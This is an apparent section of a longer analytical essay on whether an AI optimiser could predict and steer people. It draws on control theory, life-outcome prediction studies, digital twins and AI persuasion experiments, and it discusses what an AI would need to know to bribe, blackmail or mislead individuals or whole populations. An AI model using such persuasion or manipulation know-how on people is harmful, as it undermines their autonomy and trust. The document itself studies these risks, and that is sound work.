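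The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to one. Those who learned the chatbot's purpose reported arguing against it more in their own minds, and thought worse of the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that this effect might fade as people get used to such notices. The two researchers had also chosen policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

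A warning can help even if it does not reveal what a particular chatbot is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to an AI model that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models can sound confident, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Overall, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%. In the second experiment, also revealing which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

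These results support the claim that people can learn to resist a source without recognising each of its tricks. But about half of the effect remained, even though participants read the warning immediately before the conversation. Warnings may also work less well outside politics, since a warning and labels made no reliable difference to the book-selling chatbot's success. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a housing policy can look for opposing arguments, whereas a reader choosing a novel has less to argue against.

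The fuller disclosure also depends on whoever runs the chatbot reporting its instructions honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest report of the instructions would not cover ways of influencing people that the chatbot had learned in training without anyone intending it. A general warning would still apply, but it would have to accompany every conversation, including those in which the chatbot was right and the user was wrong. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether their warning would also weaken persuasion that helps people, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

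## How much an optimiser must know about people to control them

The argument from unpredictability assumes that controlling people requires predicting them. Control theorists have proved exact results about how much any controller, however intelligent, can achieve with a given range of actions and amount of information. These results apply to thermostats, autopilots and machines that influence people, but each depends on assumptions that people may not satisfy.

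### Ashby's law

The best-known result is the law of requisite variety, published in 1956 by W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who pioneered the study of control in machines and living things. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a controller with a larger variety of actions can compensate for a larger variety of disturbances. Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities.

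Suppose a restaurant wants everyone to order lentils. It has four kinds of customer and four messages, and each kind responds to each message as follows.

| | Health leaflet | Photograph of a calf | Discount | Recipe card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | lentils | fish | beef | eggs |
| Kind 2 | eggs | lentils | fish | beef |
| Kind 3 | beef | eggs | lentils | fish |
| Kind 4 | fish | beef | eggs | lentils |

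If the restaurant can tell the kinds apart and use all four messages, it can sell everyone lentils. If it has only the leaflet and the photograph, it can sell lentils to kinds 1 and 2 but not to the others. The most uniform result it can get is for kinds 3 and 4 both to order beef, so two dishes remain. With a single message, all four dishes remain.

In a table like this, the number of different outcomes can never be smaller than the number of kinds divided by the number of messages. Ashby measured variety in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The division then becomes a subtraction:

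V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The disturbances are the kinds of people and the responses are the controller's messages. With sixteen kinds of people (4 bits of variety) and four messages (2 bits), at least 2 bits of variety remain, so there are at least four different outcomes.

Ashby applied the law to dictators. He reckoned that Hitler's control over Germany, though commonly called total, amounted in this sense to the capacity of only one man. A dictator can also use the capacity of subordinates, though they bring the kind of friction Elkus describes. A chatbot that holds millions of conversations at once needs subordinates much less, so one man's capacity is a poor guide to its limits.

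### When one message works on nearly everyone

Unusually, no message in the restaurant's table makes two kinds of customer order the same dish, so getting each kind to order lentils takes a different message. The simple form of the law depends on this assumption.

Suppose instead that there are sixteen equally common kinds of customer, and that a half-price offer makes fourteen of them order lentils. The restaurant can send everyone the offer, without knowing anything about anyone, and sell lentils to 87.5% of them. If up to *k* kinds respond in the same way to the same message, the bound becomes

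V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − log₂ k

With *k* = 14 and four messages, the right-hand side is 4 − 2 − 3.8, or about −1.8 bits. Variety cannot be negative, so the law no longer rules anything out.

Principia Cybernetica Web includes a similar term for what it calls buffering. It also says that a controller does not always need at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, contrary to a popular version of the law. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet copes with a complex environment full of food and poisons.

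Ashby's law therefore limits an optimiser only to the extent that people need different messages, however much they differ in other ways. An optimiser that writes its own messages is also unlikely to run out of them. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that only what a system will do counts towards the law, not everything it can do. A chatbot that could write a million different appeals but sends everyone the same one effectively has one message. To benefit from the others, it has to know which appeal to send to whom.

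### What information is worth

The physicists Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much such knowledge can add. They measured control by how far it reduces uncertainty about the state in which a system ends up. If a person will choose one of two options with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Their theorem compares a controller that acts blindly with one that can observe the system first:

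reduction with observation ≤ best blind reduction + information from observation

Each bit of information therefore buys at most one extra bit of control.

Suppose that half of a restaurant's customers intend to order beef and half lentils, and that the waiter's only way to influence them is a remark that makes any customer switch to the other dish. If he can't tell what people intend, the remark doesn't help him, because half of them will order beef whether he makes it to everyone or to nobody. If he can tell, which takes 1 bit of information per customer, he can make the remark only to those who intend to order beef, and everyone will order lentils. If he guesses correctly 80% of the time, each guess gives him 0.28 bits, and 80% of customers order lentils. The uncertainty about each order then falls from 1 bit to 0.72, the largest reduction the theorem allows.

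The waiter needs information because his trick moves people in opposite directions, whereas a restaurant that takes beef off the menu needs none. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd compare blind control to a throttle or a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the vehicle is doing. Blind control can be very effective if an action is "many-to-one", meaning it brings systems in different starting states to the same final state.

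The theorem supports the critics up to a point. Where influence pushes different people in different directions, a controller cannot make up for missing information with more intelligence, much as Benthall argued about prediction. But the theorem does not show that the information is hard to get. The waiter, for example, needs one bit, and a regular customer's past orders might supply most of it.

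The theorem also assumes that the controller knows what its actions do. Learning this is a separate task, and human diversity can make it very hard. With sixteen kinds of customer and four messages, a restaurant has 64 combinations to test, but it can test them on a few customers of each kind and apply the results to the rest. If every customer were a separate kind, the restaurant would learn nothing about one customer from testing others, so it would have to experiment on the very person it wanted to influence.

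Touchette and Lloyd call reducing uncertainty a prerequisite of control, but not the whole of it. A waiter who insulted every customer would make their behaviour very predictable, because they would all leave, but would sell no food. An optimiser can also gain influence over people while making each of them harder to predict. If a recommendation raises a customer's chance of ordering lentils from 30% to 40%, the uncertainty about whether they will order lentils rises from 0.88 bits to 0.97, because 40% is closer to 50%.

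### Whether a controller needs a model of people

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem that sounds like the critics' premise. They call a regulator optimal if it keeps outcomes as constant as possible. They showed that the simplest optimal regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, so its actions form a kind of map of those states.

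This is a very weak sense of "model". A waiter who mentions health to joggers and price to students has a model of his customers in this sense, even if he has no idea what any of them will do tomorrow. If one offer works on everybody, the map assigns it to everybody and contains no information about people. The theorem also does not cover suboptimal regulators, and an optimiser might benefit even if it influenced people quite ineffectively.

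Conant and Ashby also point out that a controller that only reacts to errors can't avoid them entirely, which helps the critics more. If a cow's brain produces extra heat only after the blood has cooled, the blood temperature can never stay perfectly constant. The cow does better by responding to cold air on its skin before its blood cools. Likewise, a controller that steers people by noticing and correcting its failures has to fail sometimes. A news feed loses only a few clicks each time it fails, but a machine that depends on secrecy might be unable to recover from its first mistake.

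More recent work comes closer to showing that control requires prediction. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An observer could in principle reconstruct that model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes the agent can observe its environment fully, which nobody can do with people. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are partly hidden and random.

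These theorems apply mainly to mastery. A system that could make people want whatever it chose could achieve a very diverse set of goals, so it would probably need an accurate model of how people respond. The model could be probabilistic, but mastery would be impossible if nobody could learn even the probabilities. A feed that only has to increase clicks has a single goal, so the theorems do not imply that it needs such a model.

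### A million voters

Shifting an average can take far less knowledge. Suppose that each of a million voters has a 50% chance of supporting a proposal, and that a campaign raises every voter's chance to 52%. Each voter remains almost a coin toss, with an uncertainty of 0.999 bits instead of 1. But expected support rises by 20,000 votes, from 500,000 to 520,000. If the voters decide independently, the standard deviation of the total is

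√(1,000,000 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 500

The gain is forty times this, so the proposal is practically certain to win. The campaign does not need to know anything about any particular voter.

Real voters do not decide independently, because a recession or a scandal can move many of them in the same direction. Suppose such a shock changes every voter's chance of support by the same random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The proposal has an even chance of winning without the campaign, but with the campaign its chance depends on the typical size of the shock.

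| Standard deviation of the shared shock | Standard deviation of the total vote | Chance of winning with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | almost 100% |
| 1 percentage point | 10,000 | 98% |
| 3 percentage points | 30,000 | 75% |
| 5 percentage points | 50,000 | 66% |

A larger electorate does not restore the certainty, because the shock affects every voter and so does not average out. With 100 million voters and a typical shock of 3 points, the chance of winning is still 75%.

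Elections fit the independent model poorly. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested it on data from the United States and Europe in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* and rejected it. If voters behaved like independent coin tosses, a hundredfold increase in the electorate would make a single vote about ten times less likely to decide the result, but they found that it becomes roughly a hundred times less likely. *Probabilistic Voting Models with Varying Speeds of Correlation Decay* (2022) likewise reports that winning margins shrink much more slowly as electorates grow than independence implies.

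Shared shocks make the result less certain, but the campaign still adds 20,000 expected votes in every row of the table. Such a campaign is just as good for an optimiser that scores a point per vote, or for an advertiser who wants more sales, but much less reliable for someone who has to win one particular election.

These figures assume that voters do not learn to resist the campaign and that their underlying chances of support do not drift. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems even the long-run statistics change unpredictably, so a forecaster cannot always rely on averages.

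### Keeping people where they are

Mastery of people's preferences has to last, while a campaign's influence on voters is needed only until the election. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on lasting control of physical systems. To hold a noisy system in a steady state, a controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's uncertainty would start to grow if the control stopped.

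One of their examples is a switch that flips at random between two positions. As a rough analogy, imagine a person who, if left alone, switches between two opinions once a month on average. To keep this person at the chosen opinion for a fraction *ρ* of the time, a controller needs at least

(2ρ − 1) × log₂ (ρ / (1 − ρ))

bits per month. That is 2.5 bits for 90% of the time and 6.5 bits for 99%, and it grows without limit as *ρ* approaches 100%.

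A short text message can carry far more information than this. Timing is a greater difficulty. To keep the person at the chosen opinion for 99% of the month, the controller has to reverse each lapse within about seven hours on average, so it would have to check several times a day. The analogy also assumes that the controller can always change the person's mind back, which critics of mastery have most reason to doubt.

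It may take less information to confuse people than to make them agree. Leighton and colleagues show that a controller that never observes a physical system can sometimes spread it over a wider range of states than it would reach on its own. If people are similar in this respect, an optimiser that benefits from disagreement might need to know much less about them than one that tries to unite them behind a single opinion.

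### Differences in taste and differences in response

People differ in taste if they want different things, and in response if the same action affects them differently. People with different tastes can respond alike, as when a thousand customers with a thousand favourite dishes all order lentils at half price. People who share a taste can also respond differently. Tom and his neighbour both like beef, but the leaflet on heart disease affects only Tom. Elkus's observation that people have different interests is about taste, so it does not by itself show that a controller would need to treat them differently.

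For an optimiser trying to shift an average, differences between people matter most when their responses cancel out. Suppose a message raises support for a meat tax by 10 points in half of the population and lowers it by 10 in the other half. Sending it to everyone leaves average support unchanged. An optimiser that knows which half each person belongs to, which takes one bit per person, can send the message only to the half it persuades and raise average support by 5 points. But if the message raises support by 2 points in one half and by 8 in the other, the optimiser gets the same 5 points by sending it to everyone.

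To steer a particular person, an optimiser must know how that person responds, even if individual differences cancel out across the population. For example, knowing that most engineers fear for their jobs is little help in blackmailing one who is about to retire.

Mastery is a special case because the optimiser is trying to set people's tastes. Whether their existing tastes get in the way depends on the method. An argument usually has to appeal to something the listener already values, so people with different tastes respond differently, and the optimiser needs a different argument for each starting point. An addictive drug does not depend on shared values, and people who once had little in common can end up craving the same thing. An optimiser with a method like that could succeed while knowing very little about what people wanted before.

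## How well individuals can be predicted and steered

To bribe a particular engineer, an optimiser needs to know something about that engineer. Researchers have tested predictions about individuals over periods ranging from a few seconds to six years. Some predictions were hardly better than guesses, while others were nearly as accurate as people's own earlier answers. The results depend heavily on what the researchers tried to predict and what they counted as success.

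### Predicting teenagers' lives

The Fragile Families Challenge, which ran in 2017, tested how well researchers could predict children's lives using data from a long-running study of more than 4,200 American families who had a child around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and used them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household was short of necessities, and whether the family had experienced eviction, a layoff or job training. The organisers revealed the outcomes for about half the families and used the others to test the predictions.

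The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) on 160 teams that tried to predict life outcomes. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and they were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model that an expert had built using four variables.

The organisers scored predictions with a measure called R²:

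R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of guessing the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best score for grades was 0.19. The score uses squared errors, so the typical error was only about 10% smaller than from guessing the average (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9). If guessing the average typically missed a child's grades by 0.70 points, the best algorithm would typically miss by 0.63.

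Teams using very different techniques made their largest errors on the same families, so a better algorithm would probably not have helped much, at least with the data they had.

### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the reasons by interviewing 40 of the families. They deliberately included many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best algorithm predicted. They also divided prediction error into two parts:

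expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded data are identical. Learning error is the gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose many children have identical records, and half get grades of 2.0 and half 4.0. The best possible prediction for each child is 3.0, which is always wrong by 1 point, so its average squared error is 1, all of it irreducible. An algorithm that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

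The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had married, employed parents and a happy childhood. After the last predictive data were collected, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle and later dropped out of school. A boy called Charles did badly in the one term that counted because he attended online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

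In other cases the information existed but the survey missed it. At age nine, Hennessey told the researchers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. That answer did not convey that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 2.71, and she got 1.25.

Lundberg and colleagues call this error irreducible because no algorithm can remove it without different data, but such data could reduce it. A better questionnaire might have captured Hennessey's home life. Nobody could have recorded the death of Bella's father in advance, but an AI assistant that Bella talked to every day would have learned of it almost immediately. The Challenge is strong evidence that a person's life can't be planned six years ahead, but much weaker evidence against a system that stays in contact and updates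 its predictions.

### What newer methods achieve

Using more computing power on the same kind of data has not improved predictions much. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study of families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

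A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The score was 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, complicated models typically beat a model with a single variable by only 0.06. Things that change slowly can be predicted from their earlier values without a deep understanding of the person. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about forecasts of scientists' careers. The h-index, a measure based on how often others cite a scientist's papers, is cumulative, so forecasts of it look impressive without revealing much about the scientist's future work.

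Cantrell and colleagues used well-established methods and did not test newer ones, such as models that have already learned from many other tables of data. They also point out that asking the right question can improve predictions more than having a large dataset. In research on predicting births and adoptions, a small survey gave better predictions than a large government register, mainly because it included whether people intended to have children. A chatbot can also ask people about their intentions, and many users mention them without being asked.

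Language models can also use information that a table of survey answers leaves out. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models predicted cognitive ability and educational attainment from essays that British people born in 1958 had written as children. These predictions were about as accurate as those based on genetic data or expert assessments, or more accurate. Ability and education are broad, fairly stable characteristics, so this doesn't show that a model could predict from a childhood essay whether its writer would later take a bribe.

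### Simulated people

Another approach is to have a language model play a particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and colleagues built simulations of about a thousand people from two-hour interviews. The simulations answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

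This does not mean that the simulations got 85% of answers right. The figure is a ratio:

relative accuracy = simulation's accuracy / person's consistency with themselves

If people repeated 82% of their answers after two weeks and the simulations matched 70%, the relative accuracy would be 70/82, or about 85%. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable because we shouldn't expect a simulation to reproduce an answer someone gave on a whim.

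But neither figure shows how well a simulation tells people apart. If 90 people in 100 support a policy, a simulation that predicts everyone will support it is 90% accurate, but it doesn't identify the ten opponents, so it wouldn't help someone trying to steer one of them.

Correlation is a better test here because it measures whether people with higher predicted scores actually score higher. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a large study of "digital twins", language models given detailed information about particular people. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.20² = 0.04). The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information. Their answers also tended to stereotype people and make them look more rational than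 they were.

Results also vary with the language model behind the twin. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), accuracy on one pricing task ranged from 55% to 69%. How good 69% is depends on how varied the real answers were. If people turned down two offers in three, a twin that refused every offer would be about 67% accurate.

Language models simulate groups better than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicted the distribution of answers to opinion surveys without interviewing anyone or training on individual records. Its average error was a total variation distance of about 0.06, meaning that roughly 6 in 100 people would have to change their answers for the predicted distribution to match the real one. An advertiser could use a simulation like this to choose a slogan for a population, but it would not help a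 blackmailer choose a threat that would work on a particular person.

### The next choice in an experiment

Predictions are more successful over short periods. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The model is Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the specialised models that psychologists had designed for individual experiments.

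The researchers scored Centaur on the probability *p* that it had given to each choice a person actually made:

score = −average of ln(p)

Lower scores are better. When there are two options, a model that always gives each one a probability of 50% scores 0.69. A model that always gives 80% to the option the person actually chose scores 0.22. Unlike a simple count of correct guesses, this measure rewards a model when its probabilities match how often its predictions are right.

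*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether Centaur's success shows that it works like a human mind. This hardly matters to a manipulator, who can use a good prediction whatever produces it. The experimental setting matters more, because participants choose from a few fixed options under written instructions, and Centaur is given their previous choices before predicting the next one. Lundberg and colleagues had suggested that life outcomes, which are generally hard to predict, might be more predictable over very short horizons. Centaur's success is consistent with this, but it is not evidence that anyone could predict the same participants' choices next year.

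### How much error would remain

Some critics of the manipulation argument believe that people are unpredictable in principle, for example because of chaos in the brain. The results of the Fragile Families Challenge seem to support them, but they cannot separate irreducible error from learning error. All 160 teams learned from the same few thousand families, so they may all have failed because the sample was too small. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists small sample size among the explanations researchers have proposed, along with gaps in the science of child development and inherent unpredictability.

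Studying more people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Recording more about each person reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because fewer people share any given combination of characteristics. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model that included 1,000 variables and every pair of them would have 500,500 quantities to estimate, while long-running surveys rarely include more than a few thousand people.

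Researchers could separate the errors by training the same method on larger and larger samples. If its accuracy levelled off, and no other method could improve on it, the remaining error would be irreducible for that set of variables. Companies with records of hundreds of millions of users are better placed to do this than sociologists.

Asking people the same question twice gives more direct evidence. Suppose that everyone has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time, at random. The chance that a person gives the same answer on two occasions is

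0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A simulation that matches 70% of answers is then wrong 30% of the time. Knowing each person's previous answer would remove 12 points of that error. Knowing their usual answer, perhaps from asking several times, would remove another 8. The last 10 points would remain unless something could predict when people depart from their usual answers. A system that knew people's usual answers could therefore match their answers more often than they repeat them, so self-consistency is not a ceiling on prediction.

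A good deal of the digital twins' error could probably be removed too. They had detailed information about each person but barely improved on a generic model, which suggests that the language models used that information poorly. Better models might predict more accurately from the same data.

### Forecasting events and forecasting people

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison extrapolated from forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal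 forecasting contest, for the first time.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system.

A system this good at forecasting would not necessarily be able to predict Tom's behaviour. A typical contest question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The answer depends on hundreds of thousands of buyers, whose individual quirks largely average out, and forecasters can consult years of published figures. There are no such figures for Tom. A system with access to years of his messages and purchases would have something closer to such a record, but it would cover only one man, so his quirks would not average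 out against other people's.

Steering Tom also requires a causal forecast, which estimates what difference one event makes to the chance of another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes this from an ordinary forecast, which estimates whether something will happen, and a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely it is if something else happens first. Suppose a shop sends lentil vouchers mainly to people who already buy lentils. The conditional forecast that Tom will buy lentils if he receives a voucher may be accurate even if the voucher has no effect on him.

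AI systems have been weaker at this. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested conditional forecasts around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought that the systems had probably not yet caught up with top superforecasters. The institute tests causal forecasts with a strategy computer game because it can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody can rerun Tom's life in this way. A company can send vouchers to a random half of its customers, but that reveals only the average effect of a voucher.

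### An adversary that learned to steer choices

A controller that can watch each choice a person makes can influence the next few without forecasting the person's life. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan demonstrated this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained one neural network to imitate people playing a simple game, then trained a second, the adversary, to manipulate these simulated players by trial and error. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

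In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options, each of which sometimes gave a reward. An adversary tried to make them choose one particular option, the target. Before each choice it decided whether either option would give a reward, but it had to assign both options the same number of rewards over the whole game. People still chose the target about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if neither option had an advantage. The adversary tended to reward the target when players were likely to choose it, and to use up the other option's rewards when players were unlikely to choose that option.

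The adversary had a model of how people in general learn from rewards, and it adjusted to each player's choices during the game. It did not need to know anything about the player's personality or past. This is good evidence that a controller can make up for poor forecasts by correcting its course. The same method also worked in a game where the adversary chose the order of symbols to make people press a button by mistake, and in an investment game where it played the partner who decides how much money to return.

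A 70% success rate is still far from control of any particular choice. If each choice had an independent 70% chance of going the adversary's way, ten in a row would go its way only about 3% of the time. The adversary also controlled every reward in the game, whereas anyone trying to influence Tom has to compete with his friends, his habits and other advertisers. Players had no reason to care which button they pressed, so the experiment showed that the adversary could steer their choices, but not that it could change what they wanted.

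The method also relies on the simulated players resembling real ones, because manipulation developed on a model can be much weaker on people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes to images, designed to fool image-recognition software, also affect how people see them, but far less than they affect the software. An adversary that practised on today's digital twins might learn a good deal about what works on people in general, but little about what would work on a particular engineer.

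## Whether influence must be fitted to the individual

The adversary in that experiment adjusted every move to the player it faced. Personalisation means fitting a message to data about the individual who receives it, and its value depends on how differently people respond. If most people respond to a leaflet in much the same way, a campaigner who prints one version for a whole country may do almost as well as one who tailors it to each reader.

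### When personalisation pays

Imagine a campaign for a meat tax that has two messages, a leaflet about heart disease and a photograph of a calf. Half of the population cares more about health and half cares more about animals. The messages raise support for the tax, on a 100-point scale, by these amounts:

| | Leaflet | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Health-minded half | 8 | 2 |
| Animal-minded half | 2 | 6 |
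| Whole population | 5 | 4 |

If everyone must get the same message, the campaign does best with the leaflet, which gains 5 points on average. If the campaign sends each half the message that suits that half, it gains 7 points, so personalisation adds 2.

Personalisation helps only when the best message differs from person to person. Differences in how easily people are persuaded are not enough. If the leaflet moved the health-minded half by 10 points and the animal-minded half by 4, and the photograph moved them by 6 and 2, personalisation would gain nothing. The health-minded would be much easier to persuade, but the leaflet would be the better choice for both halves.

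The campaign also has to guess correctly who is who. If it puts people in the right half with probability *q*, its average gain in the original example is

7q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 5q

At *q* = 60% this comes to 5 points, the same as sending everyone the leaflet, so a campaign that guesses less accurately would do better to ignore its data.

### What personal data added in 42,357 people

The most precise estimate comes from experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, in which they also measured how much persuasion remained after a month. British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The three studies had 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 different people, because some took part in more than one.

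The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models further on conversations that had proved persuasive, about half of which came with personal information that included nine more items, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. The third used a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be. At every turn, it chose the one it rated most persuasive from 12 or 20 candidates. The personalised version of the reward model had the same information about the participant.

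Overall, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an improvement of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Several changes that required no personal data did more:

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Adding a reward model to leading companies' models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Training with ten times the computing power | 1.6 | 10.6 |
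| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Adding a reward model to openly available models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word text (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |

The figure for computing power is a projection from the trend across models. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. A reward model also raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so someone with a modest budget could build a strong persuader without collecting data on anyone. But on the leading companies' models, the reward model added barely more than personal data did.

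Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personalisation as evidence that people differ little in how they respond to political messages. That is a reasonable reading, but there are two others. The models may have made poor use of the information they had about participants, as the digital twins did. And even the chatbots without personal data could fit their arguments to the person, because people state their objections in a conversation and the chatbot can answer them. The 0.43-point gain measures only what personal data adds to a conversation, so it may miss much of the benefit of fitting arguments to a person. That benefit might explain some of the 3.6-point advantage of conversation over a fixed text, although a conversation also leaves more room for facts.

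### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots all relied on facts, and a system can give much the same facts to everyone. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

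But the claims became less accurate as their number grew. When that model had this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it had others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. An AI model with access to web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The inaccuracy probably arises because a model that has to produce two dozen facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not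 inevitable, since training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

An optimiser scored only on persuasion would have no reason to avoid inaccurate claims, because accuracy would be one of the variables its objective leaves out, as in Russell's argument. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training had an effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. A system like that could mislead a great many people without any information about them.

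### Parallel movement

Small differences in response would fit earlier work on persuasion between people. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) argues from a large set of survey experiments that facts and arguments move different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount. Democrats and Republicans start and remain far apart, but both shift a little towards the position a message supports.

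In one experiment, Coppock and two collaborators showed some participants an opinion piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, then asked all participants to rate the idea from 1 to 7. In an online sample, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a sample of journalists, lawyers and other policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29 points. Coppock considers the effects on the two parties qualitatively similar, but the effect on Republicans was about twice as large in both samples, so "parallel" describes the direction of the change better than its size.

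Coppock accepts that information does not affect everyone equally, but claims that it does not backfire by persuading one group while pushing another away. None of the experiments in the book found a case of this. If that holds generally, human diversity does little to limit a crude campaign based on arguments, because losses in one group will not cancel out gains in another. The gains do fade, however, with only a third to a half of the average effect remaining ten days later.

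Coppock excludes messages about which groups support what. Learning that Republicans in Congress favour a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. An optimiser that appeals to loyalty therefore has to know which side a person is on, but it may not need to know much else.

The finding also concerns the averages of the groups researchers measured, such as parties or age groups. People within each group could still respond very differently, so parallel movement in the averages is much weaker evidence about how to steer a chosen engineer.

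### One fact about a voter

Even when messages don't backfire, some may suit some groups better than others, as the leaflet and the photograph do. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured how much a campaign can gain by tailoring its messages. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video adverts or read only basic information about the policy. The adverts promoted a bill on American citizenship or a universal basic income. In the second, over 5,000 people saw the advert that had worked best overall, one chosen at random, or one that an algorithm had picked to suit them.

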